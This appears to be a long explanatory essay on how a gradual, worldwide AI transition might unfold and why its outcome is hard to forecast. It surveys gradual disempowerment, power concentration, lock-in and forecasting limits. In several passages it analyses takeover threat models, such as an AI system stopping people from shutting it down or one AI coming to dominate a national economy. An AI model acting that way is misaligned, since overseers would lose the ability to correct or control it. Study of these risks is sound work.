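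In a reply under the notes, Jan Kulveit argued that the head of a state or large company is often more its servant than its master. AI built for a government would serve the government as an institution, and officials would approve what it proposed. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship. Kulveit's post *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* adds that people tend to answer each worry by pointing to a different institution. They say the state will redistribute income, democratic culture will restrain the state, and consumers will shape the culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all these institutions would need people less and less at the same time.

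Davidson asked in return why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another of the paper's authors suggested that some might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power, after which their AI could do as it pleased. That might explain the choices of some leaders, but probably not those of every leader in every country. The argument is much more convincing about ordinary citizens than about elites. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability for AI agents, predicts that citizens will be safer than the argument implies, because they will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would agree that elections might continue, but they expect politicians to rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain what the law is.

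### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society moves towards disaster without resisting much. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Real societies also produce feedback that slows a technology down or changes its direction.

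Some of that feedback starts with how people interpret events. If workers believe that AI cost them their jobs, they may organise against it even when the real cause was bad management. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, but neither movement had much lasting direct effect. Many workers whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to win rules on AI, and other opponents have held hunger strikes or tried to poison training data. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost work or independence because of it.

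AI in private life could strengthen both camps. In a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions might defend them. Others might feel watched or controlled and rebel, because people often try to reassert their freedom when they feel it is threatened.

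Jedlička also doubts that every country would reach the same outcome. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control of companies and public debate. Early choices can last a long time. An 1846 law settled Britain's railway gauge, and decisions about whether to publish AI models or keep them closed could have similarly lasting effects. Jedlička therefore expects branching futures, some of which reverse or change suddenly.

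The most original part of the critique is the "social singularity", a break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. The reaction must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so an ordinary protest or a delayed regulation is not enough. The reaction could come years before the technology they fear, and might even prevent it. It could also fail, and a government that crushed it might strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička does not say when such a break would happen or how likely it is, and accepts that events could follow the disempowerment scenario for a long time before unrest erupts.

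Defenders of the disempowerment argument had already answered part of this. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and stop unrest. Duvenaud, one of their co-authors, treats conflict as a cause of disempowerment. He argues that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had no work and could protest all day, a state would collapse unless it restricted today's methods of protest. It would also have less reason to let people move around freely, because it would not need their labour. Christiano had argued that countries which slow AI down would fall behind economically and militarily.

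The disagreement is therefore mostly about when people resist and whether they win. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. In the earlier two-region illustration, a general strike would paralyse the leading region in 2035, when people still do most tasks, but in 2065 it might close little besides the kindergartens. Resistance has the best chance early on, but most people then still have jobs and rising incomes, so they have less reason to resist.

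Falling behind may also be less dangerous than Christiano suggests. If two economies start equal and one grows by 3 per cent a year and the other by 13 per cent, after forty years the slower one is about a fortieth of the size of the other. North Korea still governs itself with an economy roughly a sixtieth of the size of South Korea's, though it has nuclear weapons and a powerful ally. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would be world-wide, but the case that people could recover influence after losing it is weaker.

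### A machine economy that favours whatever grows

If people do lose control, competition may determine what the machines do. Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy whose workers are copies of human brains. Owners make more copies until a worker's pay barely covers the cost of running it. The workers who produce the most for that pay are copied most, and soon make up nearly the whole workforce. The same could happen with designed AI, because the mechanism requires only workers that are cheap to copy.

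Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a bleaker way this could end. People spend time on music, jokes and friendship, perhaps partly because these once helped their ancestors attract mates and allies. Minds that can check one another's abilities directly may have no use for such displays, and those that only work would grow faster than those that also play. They might even replace their own faculties, one by one, with more efficient modules bought from others, until no conscious being remained to enjoy what could be an enormously productive economy.

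Selection of this kind can be very slow, though. Suppose machine companies earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. Companies with 99 per cent of all capital spend a tenth of their profits on things people value, so they grow by 9 per cent a year. The rest reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent. They would need about 500 years to catch up, or about 90 if returns were 100 per cent a year. A gradual transition would therefore give people centuries to deal with this competition.

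But companies can fail much sooner than that. If spending on human needs raises a company's prices, its customers may leave within months. People who care about the long run could respond by investing as ruthlessly as everyone else now and spending the proceeds later. Davidson thinks this could preserve their share of the world's wealth, but that share would still be less than 1 per cent if it started there. Bostrom's solution was a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government or a binding agreement that stops competition from going too far.

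### Power that concentrates late

A singleton can also arise without anyone planning it, even after many countries have been developing AI for decades. Growiec and Prettner expect companies and governments to hand over decisions to AI voluntarily, because waiting for human approval would put them at a disadvantage. They expect this to be irreversible, since AI abilities would keep growing much faster than human ones. If one AI then came to dominate the others, people could not take back control.

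A commenter under *What failure looks like* describes how one AI could become dominant without being cleverer than the rest. Large human organisations waste effort because their members want different things and don't know what the others are doing. AI systems could adopt identical goals, so companies run by AI could merge without this waste. Some countries would forbid such mergers, but others would allow them in order to gain an advantage, until one AI ran a whole national economy and could overpower everyone else. In one possible ending of CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them.

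Such concentration is especially dangerous if it leads to lock-in, a state of society that is very hard to change. Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, officials disobeyed, subjects rebelled or foreign rivals won. An automated army could remove the need for obedient officers, and AI could enforce a dead ruler's wishes indefinitely. World-wide development keeps rivals in existence, which is the best protection against lock-in. But once only three or four blocs remain, their leaders might find it safer to divide the world between them than to fight. Davidson thinks that even without a coup, the economic pressures are more likely to leave a small elite in power than to disempower everyone.

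### A global brain

The Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen imagines people and machines becoming parts of one system. *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (Heylighen, 2013) argues that superhuman intelligence will be spread across all people and their devices, connected by the internet, rather than contained in a single AI. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* traces the idea back to writers such as Herbert Spencer and H. G. Wells.

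The network learns roughly as a brain does. For example, a nurse in Lagos describes an unusual rash, and the network sends the question to a diagnostic program in Seoul and a retired doctor in Lima. If the doctor's answer is more useful, the network sends similar questions to the doctor next time. After decades, most problems reach the person or program best able to solve them, without central direction. This outcome suits world-wide development better than any other because it needs many different contributors.

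The analogy with an organism is also the weakest part of the idea. Ronfeldt, in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, thinks writers like Heylighen focus too much on finding society's equivalents of organs, and too little on how people organise themselves. Unlike citizens, cells have no vote, and a healthy body destroys those that grow for their own benefit. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) warns that AI services from different companies might combine into a "megasystem" that nobody designed or understands, and that methods for controlling each service might not work on the whole. Heylighen (2017), in *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society*, hopes to guide the network towards a sustainable society that empowers diversity. That is a sensible aim, but the network's ability to solve problems would not be enough to achieve it.

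### A long plateau

The transition could also stop halfway. In CFG's plateau scenario, AI runs short of good data and investors lose patience, so progress stalls by late 2026. AI has progressed too rapidly in 2026 for that date to hold, but a plateau could still begin later. Chips or electricity could become too scarce, or Jedlička's social singularity could lead to a ban. Technologies sometimes stop well short of what is possible. For example, airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, although Concorde showed that they could.

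CFG gives the scenario two endings. In one, cheap and familiar AI tools spread while people have time to adapt. In the other, progress briefly resumes, somebody removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, and criminals use it to attack companies and local governments.

A lasting plateau is harder to explain. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) treats a plateau as one of four broad patterns for the long run, alongside extinction, repeated collapse and a "posthuman" condition of vastly greater abilities. If the chance of leaving a plateau is 1 per cent a year, the plateau has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. A permanent ban could keep the yearly chance of leaving lower, but every country would have to enforce it, and that would probably require something like a singleton.

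A plateau caused by weak links would be more comfortable. Output could still grow many times over before levelling off, and the economy would always need people, which Duvenaud says limits how bad their lives can get.

### Who decides, who gets paid, and whether it can be undone

| Outcome | Who decides | Who receives the income | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich society that people direct | Voters and owners, with advice from AI | People, through capital and taxes | Yes, while governments answer to voters |
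| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that rely on AI | At first people and AI-run institutions, later mostly the institutions | Early on, but less with each decade |
| Competitive machine economy | Nobody, since growth determines what survives | Whatever reinvests most | Only if nearly all competitors agree |
| Late concentration with lock-in | A small group or one AI | The same group or AI | Hardly ever |
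| Global brain | The network, with people as parts of it | Depends on who owns the network | In parts, at great cost |
| Long plateau | Much the same people as today | Workers and owners | Yes |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and the means to recover it. For example, a country could let AI run its tax system for ten years and then take the job back if it still had people who understood tax.

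### Is slow change safer?

The usual argument for a slow pace is that people can learn from mistakes they survive. Engineers can study each system before building a slightly stronger one, and parliaments have time to pass laws. An accident on the scale of Chernobyl could lead to strict safety rules before any AI could cause a worse one. Davidson thinks it makes sense to leave most work on gradual disempowerment until the problem starts to appear, because people will then understand it better and have stronger AI to help. Christiano also expects the problems in *What failure looks like* to be worse if progress is fast.

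But a slow transition also gives people more years in which to make an irreversible mistake, so it is safer only if learning lowers the yearly risk faster than growing dependence on AI raises it. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 per cent a year, the chance of making at least one in forty years is 33 per cent. If learning cuts the yearly risk by 5 per cent each year, so that 1 per cent becomes 0.95 per cent and so on, the forty-year risk falls to 16 per cent. If dependence raises the yearly risk by 5 per cent each year, the forty-year risk is 71 per cent.

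People's dependence on AI could grow quickly. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way to get it done, and the AI system could stop them from shutting it down. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) describes a similar chain of events in government. Officials come to see human deliberation as a wasteful delay and hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions.

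The loss may also start before AI works independently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone. If the people on those teams let the AI's values shape the results, important work could drift away from what people want even with a person in charge of every project. A good safety record can also hide such changes. If engineers fix every small failure quickly, there may never be a medium-sized one that alarms the public, and years of harmless AI can make warnings sound foolish.

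A slow pace is probably safer overall, mainly because it gives people time to deal with visible problems such as accidents, fraud and unemployment. It helps much less if people lose influence to AI in a way that makes most of them richer. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring that loss directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Governments could also test for it by having tax offices, hospitals and power grids run without AI for a few days each year. If a hospital could no longer do this, its managers would find out while there was still time to retrain the staff.

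## Why is the far side of the transition hard to predict?

A gradual transition could lead to at least six quite different kinds of civilisation, and nobody can give reliable odds on them. A common explanation, that the world beyond a singularity is unknowable, combines at least five arguments. They start from different premises, and some are much stronger than others when the transition is worldwide and takes decades.

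### Minds greater than ours

Vinge argues that technology will produce minds greater than human ones, that those minds will drive events, and that people cannot work out what a much greater mind will do. If all three premises are true, human forecasts fail once such minds take charge. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because they had to imagine in detail what technology might do. They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but by 1993 they felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer. Even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to beings no human author could describe.

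The argument depends mostly on the third premise, in which "greater" can mean two things. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs much faster and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is different in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. People could understand a weakly superhuman mind, though always after a delay, but they could not understand a strongly superhuman one.

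Chess is the usual counterexample, because it shows that someone can predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. A chess program on a phone can beat the world champion. An ordinary player can't predict the program's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but can predict with near certainty that it will win.

A human chess player can easily predict that a strong program will win because the player knows that the program is trying to win, that the rules will stay the same, and that such programs have beaten champions before. In an economy run by superhuman machines, the rules could change, and people might not know what the machines were trying to do. The chess example shows that people can predict some things about greater minds, but they would still need to find out those minds' goals.

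### The 1998 exchange

Robin Hanson thought conversations about Vinge's idea ranged too widely to test it. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that 13 of the 34 people invited to comment did so. Vinge replied to each, and anyone could then join a two-week discussion on an email list. The commentators most often criticized the word "unknowable".

Nick Bostrom treated the arrival of superintelligence as a separate question from whether anyone can predict what follows. He argued that if nobody can, nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity go well, because no present action would have foreseeable effects beyond it. He predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light, and that if several competed, part of their behaviour should be predictable from economics. His boldest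 suggestion was that the future has a fairly small number of "tracks", each leading to a world with as much as possible of whatever the builders of the first superintelligence chose to value. He reasoned that people will build it and can influence its values, and that it will be powerful enough to reshape the world to fit them.

This depends on the machine having the values its builders intended, and Bostrom accepted that a serious mistake could give it others. Even a correct prediction of the general course of events might reveal little about daily life. Someone who knew that the machine would maximize pleasure would still have to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most.

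World-wide development makes the tracks even less useful. They suit a single group that builds one superintelligence and settles its values once. If thousands of companies and governments build AI systems over fifty years, they will give those systems different values and revise the values with each version. The result will then depend on how the systems compete and bargain. That leaves mainly economic prediction, which is much less specific.

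Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. Goldfish don't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and have sciences that study minds unlike their own. Groups also understand things that none of their members could grasp alone. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, rather than impossible to predict beyond a certain point. Hal Finney added in the open discussion that even insects predict people fairly well in the few respects that concern them. A butterfly that flees from any large animal has a crude but useful model of a child with a net. However, the same model doesn't help the butterfly when people drain the meadow.

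In his replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and weakened his claim to say that superhuman progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a message to the list, found little to object to in that wording. Vinge's intuition still favoured the stronger version, but he had also come to take seriously the idea of a superhuman mind whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's, and whose power came from extraordinarily good intuition. People could talk with such a mind without any idea of where its thoughts came from. The weaker claim seems right, and it justifies very wide margins of error but not giving up on prediction.

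### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made an argument for unpredictability that does not depend on superhuman minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief, common among Marxists, that history follows laws that let people predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history and that nobody can scientifically predict that growth. It follows that nobody can predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge.

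Almost everybody accepts the first premise, so the argument depends on the second. Popper defended it by arguing that people cannot know today what they will find out only tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with a prophet in the Old Stone Age who predicts that someone will soon invent the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the prophet describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. By describing the wheel, the prophet has already invented it, so nobody else can invent it later as predicted.

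Popper thought that neither a calculating machine nor a whole society of people and machines can predict its own future results before reaching them. A fast AI might well predict what human scientists will discover next year, but a civilisation that includes the AI cannot predict in the same way what it will know in 2070.

The best objection is that many forecasts don't need to describe a discovery. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He didn't need to know how engineers would do it. METR's time horizons likewise show a trend in AI capabilities without describing the next training method. Sandberg similarly defends growth models by comparing them to population models, which leave out each couple's decision to have children but aren't accused of biological determinism. He accepts that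 technology might deviate from any simple model, but says large technological trends have often been stable.

Popper never claimed to rule out every social forecast, so he could accept most of this. But he insisted that a trend is not a law, because it lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. He noted that even a population trend that had lasted thousands of years could change within a decade. Roughly this happened to the hyperbolic trend in world population, which would have reached infinity in November 2026.

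In AI, the conditions a trend depends on include discoveries. The doubling of time horizons could slow if researchers ran out of ways to improve training, or speed up if somebody found a way for a model to learn on the job as a new employee does. Popper's argument therefore allows only conditional forecasts of trends, and nobody can reliably date the discovery that would end a trend.

We can also learn little from a trend about what people will do with the quantity that grows. Someone in 1900 who correctly extrapolated American income to 2000 would have known that people would be about seven times as rich, but not that they would have antibiotics, nuclear weapons and the internet, which matter at least as much for picturing the year 2000.

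### Small errors that grow

Forecasts can fail even if nobody invents anything and the forecaster knows all the rules, as Kay Hamacher argued in a 2006 chapter of *The future of life and the future of our civilization*. According to Sandberg, Hamacher thought the growth models of Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil were too coarse because they ignored competition, coordination and resource allocation. Hamacher instead modelled how a price forms in a market.

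Economists call this kind of model a cobweb. The quantity on sale, q, determines the price, p, and producers then use that price to decide how much to make next:

p(t+1) = D(q(t))

q(t+1) = S⁻¹(p(t+1))

D is the price at which buyers will take a given quantity, and S is the price at which producers will make it. The inverse, S⁻¹, gives the quantity producers will make at a given price. When computer chips are scarce, for example, the price is high and every manufacturer expands. The extra chips push the price down, the manufacturers cut back, and chips become scarce again. Depending on the shapes of the two curves, these swings may die out, repeat regularly or become chaotic. If they become chaotic, they never repeat, and two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different results.

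A small error in measuring the present can ruin a forecast within a decade, as an invented example shows. Suppose a robot is most useful when many other people own one too, so buyers pay little when robots are rare, and also when the market is flooded. Let q be sales as a share of the most the market could absorb, let the price be 4q(1 − q), and let producers make next year's q equal to this year's price. If q starts at 30 per cent, it is 32 per cent after six years and 45 per cent after eight. If the true starting figure was 30.3 per cent, a difference of one part in a hundred, q is 15 per cent after six years and almost 100 per cent after eight.

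The average rate at which small errors grow, written λ and known as the Lyapunov exponent, sets the prediction horizon. An initial error δ grows to δe^(λt), so the time until it reaches an intolerable size Δ is

T = ln(Δ/δ)/λ

If errors grow continuously at 10 per cent a year, a 1 per cent error becomes a 100 per cent error after ln(100)/0.1, or 46 years. Making the initial measurement ten times as accurate adds only 23 years. The table shows how many years pass before the error reaches 100 per cent.

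| Initial error | Errors grow 5% a year | Errors grow 10% a year | Errors grow 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 23 | 12 |
| 1% | 92 | 46 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 138 | 69 | 35 |

Forecasters would have to measure a hundred times as accurately to double the 46-year forecast horizon through measurement alone. Halving the rate at which errors grow would also double it. Long-term contracts or stockpiles can damp market swings, so they might extend the horizon more than better statistics would.

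Learning to expect the glut can help producers stabilize some markets, but it doesn't guarantee stability. *Chaos in the Cobweb Model with a New Learning Dynamic* (Waters, 2008) lets producers switch between naive and rational forecasts. The market may still become chaotic, or it may settle into a steady state in which one forecasting method prevails.

A stronger objection is that averages can be predictable when details are not. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in Paris on 3 July 2060, but they know that July will be warmer than January. In the robot example, sales average 50 per cent over the long run from almost any starting point. Somebody who wants to know how rich the world will be in 2065 may not care about the price of robots in any single year. Also, no one has measured λ for the world economy, so the 10 per cent is only an illustration. However, Hamacher found that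 a prediction horizon became more likely when the model simulated new products replacing old ones. This is a weak reason to expect worse forecasts during a technological transition, because it comes from a simple model of prices.

Accelerating growth also magnifies small errors, even without chaos, and this affects forecasts of the total as well as the details. Under exponential growth, a 1 per cent error in the starting size of the economy is still a 1 per cent error a century later. In the earlier hyperbolic example, where φ is 1.5 and growth starts at 2 per cent a year, the same error grows to 2 per cent after 50 years and 11 per cent after 90. After 99 years, the forecast is wrong by a factor of almost four.

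### Different futures with the same beginning

Even perfect data might not help if several futures begin the same way. The clearest example is Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, which they ran with three endings. In the first, a few tasks always need people, growth eventually fades, and the share of income going to machine owners falls towards zero. In the second, machines eventually do every task, growth explodes, and machine owners receive all the income. In the third, people's share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, growth keeps rising slowly, and machine owners' share of income stays roughly the same.

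These three economic futures are very different, yet Jones and Tonetti describe the paths to them as "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". The endings differ only in how good machines can ever become at the hardest tasks. Until automation gets close to those tasks, people do them in all three cases, and output grows in the same way. Jones and Tonetti could fit most of their model to data since 1950, but they had to choose the endings because no past data could settle them.

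Slowdowns are hard to predict for a similar reason. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) fits long historical series with curves that reach infinity, and warns that inferring a later slowdown from such data "may be very tricky". Whatever slows growth usually comes from outside the model, so the fitted date of infinity gives almost no information about when the slowdown will begin. Some fitted dates also differ from earlier estimates because the data have changed, and some have very wide margins of error.

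But forecasters can look directly at the hard tasks instead of relying on the output curve. If robots in 2045 can rewire an old building and calm a confused patient at night, the ending in which people always keep a few tasks becomes less likely, even if growth has hardly changed. The 75 years also depend on the slow settings, and in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation the endings separate within a few decades. The objection holds as long as people know which tasks to watch, but the last weak link could easily be a task nobody had thought to list.

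### Forecasts that change what happens

The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1936 that a published social forecast becomes part of the situation it describes, unlike a prediction of an eclipse, which has no effect on the moon. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would become ever poorer. The prediction helped inspire the labour movement, which then slowed their impoverishment. In 1948 Merton described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by leading depositors to withdraw their money.

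The argument depends on people hearing a forecast, believing it, and doing something large enough to change the outcome. The last step matters most, and with AI it is often plausible. Investors who expect AI to transform the economy pay for chips that make the transformation more likely. Voters who expect to lose their jobs may demand a ban, and Jedlička's social singularity is an extreme version of that reaction. A successful warning can also look mistaken afterwards. Programmers spent years repairing software that might have failed on 1 January 2000, very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the danger was real.

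The best reply came in two 1954 papers, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and another by Herbert Simon, which showed that a forecaster can allow for the reaction to a forecast. Suppose that 60 per cent of today's jobs would disappear by 2060 if nobody published a forecast, and that governments save half a percentage point of jobs for every point in a published forecast. A forecast of 60 per cent would be wrong, because governments would save 30 points and only 30 per cent of jobs would go. A forecast of 40 per cent would lead them to save 20 points, so 40 per cent of jobs would go, as forecast. If the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, and both must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, there is at least one forecast that would come true if published.

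This fails when people react in jumps. Suppose instead that governments ignore any forecast below 50 per cent, and 60 per cent of jobs then disappear. If the forecast is 50 per cent or higher, they ban most automation, and only 10 per cent of jobs disappear. No published forecast can then be right. Even when a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing how governments will react, including governments elected thirty years from now.

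Vinge replied more bluntly that people's reactions would not matter much. He argued that automation gives such an advantage in business, war and even art that banning superhuman machines only ensures somebody else builds them first. He may be right that no warning would stop every country, but a forecast could still change who builds the machines, when, and under what rules. Most people asking about the far side of the transition want to know those things too.

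### What a slow pace changes

Of these arguments, only Vinge's depends on superhuman AI. The other four would apply to any long transition, including the Industrial Revolution, so a gradual transition that stopped well short of superintelligence would still have a prediction horizon. Superhuman AI would probably bring that horizon closer, because it would make discoveries faster and give people more to react to.

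A slow pace weakens Vinge's argument more than the others. People who have worked for years with machines that improve slightly each year have a much better chance of predicting the next ones than people who suddenly encounter a superintelligence. Those who reach the 2060s, for example, will have the experience of the 2050s to draw on. Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen commentators in 1998, preferred the term "concept horizon" because the limit on prediction depends on the observer and moves with them.

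In his 1998 replies, Vinge suggested signs to watch for. One was lasting unemployment caused by machines taking over work, rather than by jobs moving to another industry. Another was that the best research groups would stop running short of scientists and engineers. A third was that programmers would begin producing large systems by methods closer to biology than to engineering, which is a fair description of training a neural network. Signs like these are useful only if they appear long enough before people have to act.

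Time also allows people to revise their forecasts. Suppose the growth rate of the world economy drifts at random, typically by half a percentage point a year in either direction. A forecast of output forty years ahead will then typically be wrong by a factor of about two, while one five years ahead will be wrong by about 4 per cent. A government that makes a new forecast every five years could manage the whole forty-year period, even though it could not have predicted at the start where the economy would end up.

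A slow transition is hard to predict because more can happen along the way. A democracy that votes every four years will hold about ten national elections between 2030 and 2070. There will also be many generations of chips, probably several financial crises and perhaps a major war. A three-year takeoff leaves room for far fewer surprises. Someone who knew which laboratory was ahead, who ran it and what its AI was trying to do might predict the result of a three-year takeoff better than that of a forty-year transition. People usually assume the opposite, partly because a fast change would feel more bewildering to live through.

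Whether a slower transition is harder to predict depends on what makes forecasting errors grow. If they grow with each calendar year, through elections, wars and changes of fashion, a slower transition makes its far side harder to predict. If they grow with each round of invention, thirty rounds add the same error whether they take three years or sixty, and a slower pace clearly helps because people can take stock between rounds. Both probably contribute, so a slow transition is likely to be harder to predict from the start but easier to manage as it happens.

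Revising forecasts also helps only with decisions that people can make again. A student who chooses a career in 2035 may not retire until 2080, but the pension fund that takes the student's first contribution has to decide how much to promise before the next five-year forecast comes out.

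## What can be forecast all the same?

The managers of a pension fund in 2035 can predict some things about the economy of 2080, even though they can't predict it in detail. They know the fund can't pay out more than its members put in and its investments earn. If machines do most of the work by then, people who own nothing will probably receive a smaller share of the country's income. It is much harder to say whether that will happen by 2045 or by 2075. Forecasts are more reliable when they depend on fewer details, so it makes sense to start with those that depend on hardly any.

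### Physical limits

If nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation that starts spreading today can reach, after t years, a sphere of volume at most 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light. Sandberg points out that exponential growth in physical resources must therefore end, even with space travel. The volume grows as the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate is 3/t, which is 3 per cent after a century, 0.3 per cent after a thousand years, and eventually falls below any constant percentage. This holds however intelligent the machines are, unless the physics is wrong.

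Energy limits would apply much sooner. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 8,700 times as much. At 3 per cent growth a year, energy use would match that sunlight in about 300 years. In the 2030 to 2070 illustration, energy use would match it around 2120 if it rose in step with output and growth then stayed at 13 per cent. Waste heat would be a problem before that. If the energy came from nuclear reactors, by about 2080 their heat would warm the planet at a rate comparable to human-caused climate change today.

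However, output need not grow in proportion to energy use, and several rich countries have grown for years without using more energy. Sandberg thinks the limits on knowledge, culture and "pure value" are less clear. Physics does limit how much information an object can hold, but for an object of one kilogram and one metre the limit is around 10⁴³ bits, which rules out an infinite amount of information but little else. Physical limits therefore provide the most certain long-run forecasts, but they are little help in forecasting 2070.

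### Arithmetic and competition

Some economic forecasts follow from arithmetic. Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share of income. If output grows twenty-one-fold and labour's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent, total wages still rise 3.5-fold. They fall only if labour's share drops below about 3 per cent. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the machines will be doing, but it can't predict labour's share or which workers will get the money.

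Forecasts based on competition need the extra assumption that competition will last. If many companies can run copies of the same AI lawyer, the price of a contract should fall towards the cost of the computing power, and contracts should become cheap compared with plumbing. But the price might not fall this far if a single company owned the only good AI lawyer, or if the law required a human signature on every contract. These forecasts are therefore more useful for a world-wide transition than for one led by a single project.

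Conditional forecasts also avoid giving a date. The explosion condition, for example, gives the level of automation at which growth would take off without predicting when anyone will reach it. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI achieved certain hypothetical results in AI research. Nobody can check such forecasts if the condition never comes true.

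### How dated forecasts have done

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the foundation Open Philanthropy reviewed forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found the record too poor to show whether such forecasting works. Most old forecasts were too vague to score. Few included probabilities, and almost nobody had compared them with a simple rule such as assuming no change.

For a 2023 paper, Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Tetlock's team deliberately chose things that change slowly, so these results probably make long-range forecasting look more accurate than it is, especially for AI, which has been changing quickly.

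The record on AI is worse. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reviews 38 questions from 2022 whose answers are now known. AI models scored much higher on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than participants expected, and superforecasters underestimated the scores most.

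In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that most had underestimated it. In August 2025 Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 per cent by September of that year. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen.

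Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on output or employment. Todd was partly judging his own work, and 18 months is a short test for questions about 2070. Even so, the pattern gives good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in AI capabilities, but much less reason to distrust forecasts of slow economic growth.

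### What forecasters expect now

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed survey of AI's economic effects, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public about the United States. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 per cent of the experts they invited finished it.

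Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, can do years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance, moderate progress 47 per cent and slow progress 39 per cent. The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth, with the two groups of AI experts combined.

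| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

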